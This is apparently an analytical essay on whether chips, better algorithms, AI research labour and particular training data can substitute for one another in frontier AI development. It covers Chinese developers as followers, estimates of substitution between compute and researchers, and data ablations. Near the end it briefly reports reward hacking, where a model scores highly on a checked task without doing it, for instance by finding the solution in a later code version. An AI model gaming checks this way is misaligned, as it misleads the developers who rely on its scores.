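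### Why following takes less compute than leading

Chinese AI is not as far behind as China's shortage of compute would suggest. Unemployment Labs estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on 2,000 to 3,000 Blackwell chips, each worth about 2.5 H100s. If Moonshot has ten times that many chips in total, it has the equivalent of around 60,000 H100s, or 4% of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. By the delay formula used earlier, Moonshot should then be about 15 months behind, which is about twice the measured gap.

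Moonshot and other Chinese developers benefit from being followers. The first developer to reach a new level of capability doesn't know which methods will work and spends most of its compute on experiments, many of which fail. A follower knows that the result is possible and often knows roughly how the leader achieved it, from papers, published models and former employees. It can also use methods and chips that have improved since then.

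Suppose the leader uses 1 unit of compute for its final training run and 3 for experiments. If efficiency grows 2.7-fold a year, the same run needs only about 0.56 units seven months later. If the follower can also skip two thirds of the experiments, it uses 0.56 + 1 = 1.56 units in total, or 39% of the leader's 4.

Comparisons between actual models are harder to interpret. In August 2025, DeepSeek-V3.1 matched the index score of xAI's Grok 3, released six months earlier, with about a hundredth of the training compute. This mostly shows that Grok 3 was inefficient, because DeepSeek's R1 had reached the same score a month before Grok 3 did. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-Thinking, released in July 2025, is a better example of catching up with less compute. It scored higher than Anthropic's five-month-old Claude 3.7 Sonnet with about a seventh of the compute. American companies can also repeat old results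 with less compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, also released in August 2025, scored about the same as DeepSeek-V3.1 and used only a little more compute.

Followers can also train their models on the answers of the leader's model, which is called distillation. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). In September 2026, three American security agencies made similar accusations against Chinese developers. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

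Sixteen million exchanges, even at several thousand words each, would be less than 1% of the text in a large pre-training run. Distillation therefore can't replace pre-training, but it can save much of the work of finding good solutions to difficult problems, because the leader's model has already found them.

K3's poor hacking results fit this explanation. The public versions of American models have safeguards against writing attack programs, so a lab copying their answers would find few examples. But Moonshot may simply have put less effort into hacking.

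Distillation makes Chinese progress depend partly on American chips that Chinese companies don't own. If American developers lost those chips, their models would improve more slowly, and followers would have less to copy. The controls never took chips away from those developers, so the Chinese case provides little evidence about how fast the frontier would advance with fewer chips.

### What would settle the question

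The November 2026 rule could provide a better test if the US government enforces it. Some Chinese developers rely heavily on rented foreign chips and others mostly use chips in China, so researchers could compare how far each group falls behind after the 90-day deadline in February 2027. They would need to know how much compute each developer had before and after the deadline, use private benchmarks that developers can't train for, and check that the two groups were progressing at similar rates beforehand.

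Averages for the whole country would probably be too imprecise to show the effect. If Chinese developers lost a quarter of their compute, the delay formula predicts that they would fall behind by another six weeks, but current estimates of the gap differ by as much as six months. A company that lost 80% of its compute should fall behind by about seven and a half months, which would be easy to see. However, companies that lost their rented chips might outbid others for chips inside China, and the comparison group would then lose compute too.

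That comparison would still be about followers. Evidence about the frontier would have to come from a developer with as much money and talent as the leaders but far fewer leading chips, and no way to copy the leaders' models. If such a developer repeatedly reached new capabilities first, leading chips would look replaceable.

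## Whether better algorithms and more research can replace compute

Chinese developers have made up for missing chips partly by copying. A developer at the frontier has nobody to copy, so its own researchers would have to find better methods. If that were easy, neither compute nor the supply chains for chips, memory and packaging would be necessary for progress.

Developers use compute for experiments, training and inference, which now includes running the models that help with research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) treats these as separate inputs.

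Training runs, experiments and AI assistants all use compute, but each has different substitutes. A more efficient algorithm reduces the compute that a training run needs, but researchers usually need experiments to find it. Choosing experiments carefully reduces the compute needed for experiments, but not for the final training run. People can take over work from AI assistants, but they can't do the calculations that training requires. A company can move chips between the three uses, so saving compute on one frees chips for the others. But a chip shortage affects all three at once, and the company would then need a substitute for each.

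### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to estimate how easily researchers can replace experimental compute. In their model, A is the quality of a laboratory's algorithms, K its research compute and L its research staff:

rate of improvement in A = θ × A^φ × F^λ

F = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

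F is research effort, which combines compute and staff using the same constant-elasticity formula as before. In this formula, σ measures how easily one replaces the other, and γ is the weight on compute. The exponent φ describes whether improvements get easier or harder to find as algorithms get better, λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work, and θ is a constant.

Nobody can observe research effort directly, so Whitfill and Wu inferred σ from how laboratories spent their money. A laboratory that keeps its costs down will use more compute per employee when wages (w) rise relative to the price of compute (r):

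ln(K/L) = σ·ln(w/r) + constant

If w/r doubles and compute per employee quadruples, σ is 2.

This raw-compute version ignores the growth of the models themselves. An experiment large enough to guide the design of GPT-2 may reveal little about GPT-4. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a frontier-experiments version, which replaces research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it can pay for. That number is proportional to K/T, where T is training compute, and the equation becomes

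ln(K/L) = σ·ln(w/r) + (1−σ)·ln(T) + constant

Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, each covering one laboratory in one year between 2014 and 2024. The laboratories were OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek, and 11 of the observations were of DeepMind. Wages came from financial statements where possible and otherwise from sources such as job advertisements. They had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024.

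| Sample or method | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |

The numbers in brackets are standard errors, which are unreliable with only four laboratories. In the main results, σ is either 2.58, which makes compute and researchers easy substitutes, or −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that researchers can't replace frontier experiments at all.

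Whitfill and Wu say the raw-compute results show substitutes in every check they tried. However, changing how they calculated compute prices reduced the elasticity of substitution (σ) to 0.89, and a value below 1 indicates complements.

### How much the assumptions decide

The two versions can give opposite answers about a single laboratory. Suppose that over some years wages quadruple relative to the price of compute, the laboratory's staff quadruples, and its training compute grows 128-fold. If research compute is always a third of training compute, it has grown 128-fold too, or 32-fold per employee. In the raw-compute version,

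σ = ln(32)/ln(4) = 2.5

The laboratory seems to have responded eagerly to cheap compute. But a frontier experiment is now 128 times as large, so its price has risen 32-fold relative to wages. The laboratory can still afford the same number of these experiments, which it now divides among four times as many staff. In the frontier-experiments version,

σ = ln(4)/ln(32) = 0.4

The fixed ratio of one third matters because it keeps the number of frontier experiments constant. Whitfill and Wu admit in a footnote that their frontier-experiments estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The table shows how the example changes when research compute and training compute grow at different rates.

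| Growth in research compute | Frontier experiments | σ, raw compute | σ, frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8-fold | Fall to a sixteenth | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 32-fold | Fall to a quarter | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| 128-fold (fixed ratio) | No change | 2.5 | 0.4 |
| 512-fold | Quadruple | 3.5 | 0 |

If the assumed ratio of research compute to training compute is wrong by the same factor every year, neither estimate of σ changes, because the constant absorbs the error. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, which would make research compute nine times training compute instead of a third of it. Even an error that large wouldn't affect the estimates if it were the same every year. They would change if the true ratio changed over the years, and nobody outside the laboratories knows whether it did.

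The assumption also changes what the frontier-experiments result measures. Research compute, on the left of the equation, is training compute divided by three, and training compute also appears on the right, so the equation reduces to a regression of staff numbers on relative prices and training compute. An estimate of −0.10 then means that when wages were 10% higher relative to the price of compute, a laboratory with the same training compute had about 1% more staff. AI companies were hiring fast and bidding up wages at the time, so it isn't surprising that high wages didn't reduce their staff. The estimate is therefore weak evidence about whether a researcher can replace an experiment.

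Whitfill and Wu tried to address this problem by using only the pay differences that came from local wage levels. The estimates hardly changed, at 2.77 and 0.13, but in the frontier-experiments version, local wages only weakly predicted the prices laboratories faced.

The raw-compute result has a different weakness, which is that it rests on the assumption that falling prices caused all the growth in compute per employee. Laboratories also bought more compute because they learned that larger models worked better and because investors gave them more money, so 2.58 is probably too high. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu wrote with others, calls their 2025 findings inconclusive.

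### What each estimate would mean for a chip shortage

Compute is a large share of research costs, so losing a lot of it would hurt a laboratory even if σ were high. Suppose a laboratory spends 60% of its research budget on compute, roughly the share that Epoch AI's estimates imply for Anthropic in 2025, and loses half of that compute.

| σ | Research effort lost with the same staff | Staff needed to make up the loss |
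|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 32% | 2 times as many |
| 0.89 | 34% | 3.2 times as many |
| 0.5 | 38% | No number would be enough |
| 0 | 50% | No number would be enough |

The immediate loss is between a third and a half whatever σ is. The uncertainty about σ matters much more for whether the laboratory could recover by hiring. Even in the most favourable case, it would have to double its skilled staff, and if σ is below about 0.58, no amount of hiring would be enough.

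In the frontier-experiments version, if the laboratory also halved the compute for each training run, it could still run as many near-frontier experiments as before, because each would need only half the compute. A company could therefore protect either its research or the size of its training runs, but would have trouble protecting both.

### Algorithms that need compute to pay off

Better algorithms replace compute only if they also work for a developer who has little of it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* tested this by removing improvements from small language models and measuring how much extra compute the models needed. Most of the improvements individually saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the switch from LSTMs to transformers, gave a 7.9-fold gain at this scale. Multiplying the separate gains gives a 21.7-fold gain, so the improvements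 overlap.

The researchers then trained LSTMs and transformers of several sizes. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extending this trend to the large models of 2023 gives transformers a 352-fold advantage. The other improvement that depends on scale is the Chinchilla rule, published in 2022, for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. It adds a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the 3,360-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023.

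Transformers thus made additional compute more valuable. Over those eleven years, efficiency improved about 2.1-fold a year for developers whose compute kept growing, but only about 1.3-fold a year for a developer whose compute stayed at 10^16 FLOP. If future improvements resemble past ones, algorithmic progress would probably slow for a developer whose chip supply stopped growing.

The efficiency growth usually quoted depends on which older method is the baseline. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each piece of text, are about twice as efficient as ordinary transformers at any scale. A series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models therefore shows no efficiency growth when compared with ordinary transformers, but 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, purely because the models are getting larger. Anyone who expects efficiency growth to make up for missing chips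 should check that it wasn't measured against a method that developers abandoned years ago.

Scarce compute also makes good ideas harder to recognise. An improvement that helps only in large models may look modest or even harmful in a small test, so a laboratory with only enough compute for small tests might reject it.

These conclusions rest on long extrapolations. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, and more careful tuning might have improved the LSTMs' results. The study also didn't test improvements in data or cover anything after 2023, including most of the progress in reinforcement learning. The finding that gains depend on scale is better supported than the estimates of their exact size.

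### Compute and private methods

Leading companies might owe their position to secret methods more than to chips. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tested this using 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They related each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, its release period and its developer:

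ln(y/(1−y)) = β0 + βc·ln(compute) + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Here y is the share of questions the model answers correctly. The period effect captures progress that everyone shares, the developer effect captures private methods, and the remainder captures whatever is specific to one model.

One study attributes 80–90% of performance at the frontier to training compute. In its data, tenfold more compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. The best-scoring model's training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold between Meta's Llama 2 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which multiplies the odds by about 19. Shared algorithmic progress was equivalent to a 7.5-fold increase in compute, which only doubles the odds.

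The 5,000-fold increase is probably an overestimate. By the paper's formula, Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10^23 FLOP to train, so GPT-4.5 would have needed about 4 × 10^27. That is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for the largest training run on record. If GPT-4.5 used no more compute than that run, the increase was at most 600-fold, and compute still accounts for about three quarters of the combined gain from compute and shared progress. Llama 2 was also behind the frontier in 2023, since OpenAI had already released GPT-4.

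Below the frontier, better methods replaced a great deal of compute. Among the main developers, the compute needed to reach a low fixed score fell 50-fold in about two years. Some companies were consistently more efficient than others. Microsoft was an estimated 60 times as efficient as small developers, and DeepSeek 2.3 times. Efficiency also varied greatly within companies. After adjustment for developer and release period, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th.

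This pattern fits the Chinese experience, in which followers reached old results with much less compute while the leaders kept moving ahead. But it doesn't show how well a leader would do with fewer chips, because companies with more compute also tend to have more money, better data and more researchers. The formula for compute counts only the model's size and the amount of text it was trained on. It omits the experiments used to develop a private method, so some of the "secret sauce" may itself have required compute.

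### AI researchers run on chips too

A laboratory can also get research labour from AI models instead of hiring people, but that takes inference compute. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models how far AI labour can replace people in research. In the model, research consists of many tasks, some of which AI can do. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, so very fast coding is of limited use if nobody can decide what to build. If AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited inference compute would raise research capacity only about sixfold, because people would still have to do the other half.

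The model also gives estimates of how losing inference compute would affect research. Suppose AI can do half the tasks and supplies nine times as much labour as the human staff. Losing half of the inference compute would then reduce research capacity by 15%. Losing all of it would reduce capacity by about three quarters, with people taking over the automated tasks, so inference compute is valuable in this model but not essential. However, Tadepalli deliberately leaves out training and experimental compute, so his results can't show that research would survive a general chip shortage.

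Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, call the evidence mixed on whether a lack of compute for experiments would slow AI research. They think it depends on whether experiments have to grow along with frontier training runs, which is where Whitfill and Wu's two versions differ. Small experiments may show little about what works in much larger models, but researchers can already predict some results from very small experiments and may get better at it.

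A few measurements now exist of how much experimental compute a skilled researcher saves. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, gave human experts and AI models eight research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Each attempt had a budget of 40 hours on one H100. The human or model under test chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coder carried them out for everyone, so that programming skill wouldn't affect the comparison. The score was a compute multiplier:

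compute multiplier = GPU hours the expert needs / GPU hours the model needs to reach the same result

Anthropic's Opus 5.5 did best, with a multiplier of 2.3 and a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37. If the same multiplier applied throughout a laboratory's research, replacing its human experts with Opus 5.5 could make up for losing 57% of its experimental compute (95% interval 13% to 77%).

That is the best direct evidence that research skill can replace experiments, but the problems were small and gave quick feedback. The budget also allowed only one experiment at a time on one chip. A multiplier of 2 therefore means finishing in half the time rather than using half as many chips in parallel, because a longer series of experiments gives a researcher more chances to learn from earlier results. The budget also excluded the compute that the models used for thinking, so some of the saving may have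 come from using chips to think instead of to experiment.

### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research. According to *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), this finding was based on interviews with 12 senior staff and an internal index of 92 tests. After the start of April, the index rose by 0.118 points a month, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more investment and compute.

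In an interview at the end of November, reported in Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026), DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, credited AI-assisted research with speeding up the company's recent progress. He also listed Google's computing infrastructure and custom chips among its advantages.

Both accounts may be right, since Google released more models between the two and AI assistance may have improved. The October account deserves more weight because it came with a measured trend, while Kavukcuoglu was promoting his company's products. Even if he is right, AI assistance hasn't clearly replaced compute at Google, because the company increased both. Vihan Jain, who leads its work on AI self-improvement, has described a training team asking for a quota of Argon instead of raw chips. That team had found a better use for compute but still needed chips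 to run Argon.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that some scarcity helps researchers find more efficient algorithms. In the same interview, covered in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*, he said that everyone in the industry wished they had twice the compute they had planned for, and that Google was giving up cloud revenue to keep its frontier researchers supplied. If Google thought the efficiency gains from scarcity were a good substitute for chips, it would have sold more of that capacity to its cloud customers.

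### Measuring σ with an experiment

Better results among heavier users of compute don't prove that the compute caused them. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that AI agents that used more of their compute budget got better scores, with a correlation of 0.55 over 312 runs even with the agent and model held fixed. But an agent whose search is going well may keep going, so the success may have caused the higher compute use.

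A company could avoid this problem by randomly assigning different amounts of compute to similar research teams for several months. It would vary the number of researchers separately and keep the teams from sharing results. It would then measure how much each team's methods improved efficiency, using models of several sizes to capture improvements that appear only at large scale. The company would also have to count the inference compute used by each team's AI assistants, because teams with little compute for experiments could otherwise make up for it by using the assistants more.

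The budgets need to differ a lot. If compute and staff each make up half of a team's costs, the constant-elasticity formula predicts the following research effort, as a percentage of normal, when only compute changes:

| σ | Compute doubled | Compute cut by 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 108% | 11% |
| 0.5 | 133% | 18% |
| 1 | 141% | 32% |
| 2.58 | 147% | 46% |

Doubling the compute budget would easily distinguish a σ of 0.1 from 0.5, but would hardly distinguish 1 from 2.58. Cutting it by 90% would do the reverse. A good experiment would include both changes, and would also double both staff and compute for some teams to show how much progress depends on the overall scale of research.

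Cunningham and colleagues propose a similar trial but warn that it would be expensive. They suggest two cheaper alternatives. A company could run the trial with AI systems instead of human researchers, or ask its managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both. If managers expected little from doubling either input alone but a great deal from doubling both, that would suggest a low σ. Their answers would still be guesses, and a manager who wants more chips has a reason to exaggerate their value.

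The experiment can already be run on a small scale with AI researchers. *RSIGym* (2026) is a test environment that charges an AI researcher for generating data, training models and evaluating them, and stops its work when the budget runs out. Experimenters can change only the total budget. Because the AI researcher decides how to spend it, they could also see which uses of compute it gives up first.

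One addition would test whether research depends on raw compute or on near-frontier experiments, which is where Whitfill and Wu's two versions disagree. Some teams would look for methods for a training run of the current size, and others, with the same staff and budget, would look for methods for a run ten times larger. If research depends on raw compute, both groups should do equally well. If it depends on near-frontier experiments, the larger target should set a team back as much as losing 90% of its budget.

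## Testing whether particular data are necessary

Testing whether a source of data is necessary is much easier than testing how much research depends on compute. A developer can run an ablation, which means removing the data, retraining a model and comparing the results. To test its dependence on compute, a company would have to take chips away from its own staff for months. "Data" covers several inputs with separate supply chains, so a developer first has to specify which one to test.

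### Who supplies the data

| Kind of data | Main suppliers in 2026 | What developers pay |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | Website owners, through crawlers (programs that collect pages) or the free Common Crawl archive | Usually nothing |
| Licensed works | Publishers and forums | About $400 million in all to News Corp, $60 million a year to Reddit |
| Code | Programmers who publish their work, much of it on GitHub | Usually nothing |
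| Human ratings | Surge AI, Scale AI | No separate figures |
| Expert-written tasks | Mercor, Handshake, Micro1, Turing | $200 to $2,000 a task |
| Practice environments | Start-ups, developers' own teams, data vendors | $20,000 for a copied website, up to $300,000 for a copy of a product like Slack |

The licence fees come from Exame's *Quanto custa treinar uma IA?* (2026). The prices of tasks and environments come from Barber and Denain, who questioned 18 people at AI companies and their suppliers for Epoch AI's newsletter.

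Human ratings are people's judgements of a model's answers. Contrary Research reports that Surge AI has more than a million raters and experts, and contracts with most of the leading developers. For expert-written tasks, specialists also write the questions and the marking scheme. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes how Alice Chiao, a doctor who works through Mercor, asks a model the questions that patients and physicians ask. Mercor's experts grade the answers against a rubric they draw up with others in their field. A practice environment is a simulated workplace, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, where a model carries out tasks during reinforcement learning.

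Some of this material was never on the web. OpenAI and Handshake have asked contractors to upload real files from past and present jobs after deleting confidential details, according to Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI ζητά από συνεργάτες να ανεβάζουν πραγματική εργασία*.

*OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports that Mercor's revenue reached $614 million in the first half of 2026, 91% of it from developers of foundation models. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* reports that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. Anthropic discussed spending more than $1 billion on practice environments in a year. That would be under 3% of its compute spending, which Epoch AI puts at close to $40 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026. Exame cites industry reports that data make up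 as much as 30% of the cost of training some advanced models. That share is hard to reconcile with these figures.

Tasks are cheap compared with the compute that developers spend on them. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes that a model makes 64 attempts at a task, using 500,000 tokens (pieces of text, each about 0.8 of an English word) per attempt, at $15 per million tokens. The compute then costs $480 each time the developer uses the task, or $2,400 for five uses, so it makes little sense to save a few hundred dollars by buying a bad task. Mechanize sells such tasks and has an interest in this conclusion, but buyers have also become more selective. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026) reports that Chinese developers now run ablations on the data they buy and blacklist vendors whose data are poor.

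### Removing a source and training again

A good ablation changes only the data and keeps the model's size, settings and amount of training the same. The tester also has to decide what, if anything, replaces the removed data. Training on fewer tokens measures how much worse the model gets without a replacement, but a claim of necessity depends on how much worse it gets when more text from other sources is added.

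Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) took the second approach in *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* to find out what developers lose by respecting robots.txt, the file website owners use to tell crawlers to stay away. They trained three models with 1.5 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers) on 100 billion tokens each. Training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token, so each model needed roughly 9 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 26 days on a single H100 running at 40% of its peak speed for 16-bit arithmetic.

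| Training text | Average score on ten tests |
|---|---|
| Everything in the collection | 42.5 |
| Without sites that block AI crawlers (8% of tokens) | 42.8 |
| Also without 1,158 news publishers (about 4% more) | 42.6 |

Removing the blocked sites doesn't seem to have hurt performance, but the averages contain a lot of noise. The second model's lead comes entirely from one test, on which it scored 57.5 against 52.2. On the other nine it was 0.3 points behind. All three models also scored about 20% on a test with five answer choices, which is no better than guessing, so that test couldn't have revealed any harm.

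Fan and colleagues did find that models trained without the blocked sites performed worse on facts from tables and lists, and on claims that someone had altered to mislead the model. When they continued training such a model with the blocked medical sites included, its medical knowledge improved. The developer of a medical model might therefore need data from publishers that the developer of a general chatbot could do without.

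Removing a publisher from a dataset doesn't remove everything it published. In the full collection, 0.354% of documents shared a 50-word passage with the *New York Times*. After filtering, 0.267% still did, mostly because other sites had republished the articles.

Overlap between sources can also mislead a tester who removes one source at a time. If two encyclopedias contain the same facts, removing either one alone does no harm, and the tester may conclude that both are unnecessary. The Data Shapley method avoids this by averaging a source's effect over every possible combination of the others. With 30 sources, that would take about a billion training runs.

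### Models trained only on open text

In *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) tested whether developers could do without unlicensed text. They collected 7.6 terabytes of text from 30 sources that are out of copyright or licensed for anyone to use for any purpose. These include research papers, patents, court decisions, old books, code and transcripts of YouTube videos.

Filtering reduced the collection to 1.8 terabytes, mostly by discarding code. The researchers then trained a small model on each large source to see how useful it was. They used only a quarter of the patents, the largest source after filtering, and repeated research papers and question-and-answer forums six times. The final mix contained a trillion tokens, of which only about 0.3 trillion were unique.

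In the first comparison, the researchers trained identical 1.7-billion-parameter models on 28 billion tokens from each of several collections. The model trained on the open mix averaged 40.8 on seven tests. It beat the models trained on three earlier open collections (36.2 to 37.6) and on the Pile, an older collection that includes unlicensed text (39.6), but not the one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of ordinary web pages (43.7). It did slightly better than the FineWeb model on school and university subjects, but much worse on everyday situations (39.9 against 48.2 on one test). The researchers suggest it did worse on everyday situations because open text contains few personal blogs and little about hobbies or sport.

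They then trained two larger models, called Comma, with 7 billion parameters each. The last column below leaves out the two coding tests.

| Model | Training tokens | Average, all 11 tests | Average, nine non-coding tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, first version | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 58.9 |
| Llama 1 | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 59.9 |
| OpenLLaMA | 1 trillion | 54.5 | 59.8 |
| Comma, second version | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 60.6 |
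| Llama 2 | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 62.1 |
| DeepSeek LLM | 2 trillion | 58.8 | 62.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 69.1 |

Comma matched models of the same size and training budget that were trained on unlicensed text. Its advantage over Llama came from coding, and without the coding tests it was 1 to 1.5 points behind. That is a small loss from giving up nearly all of the ordinary web. However, the other models also differed in filtering, settings and share of code, so the comparison wasn't a pure ablation. Most of them dated from 2023, so Comma may also have benefited from two years of better methods.

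### Why a small test may mislead

By the same rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the second Comma model took about 8 × 10^22 FLOP to train. xAI's Grok 4 took around 6,000 times as much.

The biggest problem in extending the result to that scale is the quantity of open text. There was enough for Comma because Comma needed little. Alibaba's Qwen3, released in 2025, was trained on more than 100 times as many tokens as the number of unique tokens in Comma's mix. A frontier developer limited to that mix would have to repeat it far more times than anyone has shown to be useful. The supply of open text is growing, and about half of the Common Pile dates from 2020 or later, but that growth falls far short of a hundredfold increase.

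Ablations on small models can also understate the value of data. A model with little capacity may be unable to retain rare facts from medical journals, for example, so removing the journals would hardly change its score. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026) found in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* that earlier recipes for training on limited text eventually make a model worse as it gets more compute, partly because researchers had tuned settings on small models and never adjusted them. Someone running an ablation with such settings might mistake their effect for a problem with the data.

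The evidence on crawler blocks now extends to larger models. In *Apertus*, Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) applied websites' current blocks to pages collected before the blocks existed, and still had enough text to train a 70-billion-parameter model. But they didn't train a second model of that size with the blocked pages included, so nobody knows how much the missing text would have improved the model.

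### The forecast that text would run out

In November 2022, Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues predicted in *Will we run out of ML data?* that developers would use up high-quality text before 2026 and low-quality text between 2030 and 2050. Their 2024 revision, *Will we run out of data?*, moved the main date to 2028, with a range from 2026 to 2032.

They estimated the supply from the size of Google's index, which has about 250 billion pages with 7,000 bytes of text each. At roughly 4 bytes per token, and after allowing for uncertainty, the total was about 510 trillion tokens. They judged that 10 to 40% of this was good enough to use and that developers could train on it several times. For example, training three times on a fifth of the text is equivalent to using about 300 trillion tokens. The largest training sets held around 10 trillion tokens in 2024 and were growing 2.4-fold a year. At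 that rate, they would reach 300 trillion in four years.

Epoch AI explains that the date moved because researchers found that carefully filtered web pages were at least as useful as books and papers, and that repeating text did less harm than expected. The first finding made the stock of good text five times larger, and the second added another factor of two to five. The first forecast failed because it underestimated how much text was usable, and progress has continued past its date.

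The second forecast is still unresolved. Developers rarely disclose how much text they use, so outsiders can't tell how close the largest training sets are to the limit. The date also depends on how developers train their models. Many overtrain, which means they train a smaller model on more text than would make the best use of training compute, because small models are cheaper to run afterwards. Epoch AI calculated that overtraining by a factor of 5 would use up the stock by 2027, and by a factor of 100 as early as 2025.

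Running out of new text wouldn't stop progress immediately either. Developers could train larger models on the same text. Epoch AI estimated that this could match the gains from up to 100 times more compute before levelling off.

### What could replace more human text

The easiest response is to repeat text. The second Comma model was trained on the first one's mix twice, and on some sources as many as 16 times. Its average score still rose by 2.7 points, but its score on one set of difficult science questions fell from 52.8 to 45.8. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens. After too many passes, the models fitted those tokens so closely that they got worse at predicting new text. Making the model larger didn't solve this, since one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

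Kim and colleagues got much further by changing the training method. They increased weight decay, a setting that discourages a model from memorising, to about 30 times its usual value. They also combined several separately trained models into an ensemble by averaging their predictions. They estimate that the standard method would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result. In a separate test on mathematical web pages, an ensemble trained on 4 billion tokens outperformed a model trained the usual way on 73 billion.

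In October 2026, Baron and colleagues extended this work by finding how the settings should change as models grow. With 100 million tokens, they reduced perplexity (roughly, the number of words a model chooses between at each step) by 14% compared with an earlier recipe, and results kept improving with more compute.

These are good results, but frontier training sets are at least 100,000 times larger than the ones tested. The methods also use more compute to make up for having less text, so a developer short of both text and chips would gain much less from them than one short only of text. An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much compute to train as one of them, although Kim and colleagues then transferred 83% of the benefit to a single small model.

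Synthetic data, which AI models write, could provide far more text. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI's models were already producing about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024, or 36 trillion a year. To train its R1 model to reason, DeepSeek used tens of millions of tokens of human-written problems, and the model generated trillions of tokens of attempts to solve them. Human text was a tiny part of the total at that stage, but R1 had first learned language from an ordinary pre-training set.

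Exame reports on Oxford research showing that models trained mainly on other models' output can get steadily worse as errors and simplifications accumulate. This is a strong reason not to replace human text with unfiltered output, but a weaker one against synthetic data in general, because developers can discard wrong answers before training on the rest. It is harder to tell whether a model can write anything that teaches it abilities it lacks. So far, synthetic data look like a good way to get more out of human text, and there is no good evidence that a developer could start without human text.

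Automatically checked tasks solve part of this problem, because the feedback comes from testing the answer instead of from the model's own writing. Kantrowitz (2026) reports in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that reinforcement learning made up more than half of Scale AI's training work in February 2026, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. A Scale AI manager told Kantrowitz that skills learned this way carry over only partly to new kinds of task.

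Checking whether a model has done a task is difficult. Barber and Denain's interviewees worried most about reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the task. On a programming problem, for example, it might find the solution in a later version of the same code. Tests can also be wrong. Huxiu reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a well-known set of programming tasks, after finding substantial faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks it examined. And a model that always fails a task learns nothing from it, so developers want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. Training on checked tasks can therefore extend what a model learned from text, but it can't replace the initial training on text.

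### Blocked crawlers, court rulings and lost suppliers

Websites began blocking AI crawlers in large numbers in mid-2023, and about 79% of large news sites now do, according to Exame. Fan and colleagues' results suggest that no single publisher is necessary for a general model, and perhaps not even news publishers as a group. But the blocks are a poor test of whether web text as a whole is necessary, because they apply only to new visits. Developers still have the pages they collected earlier, and Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008.

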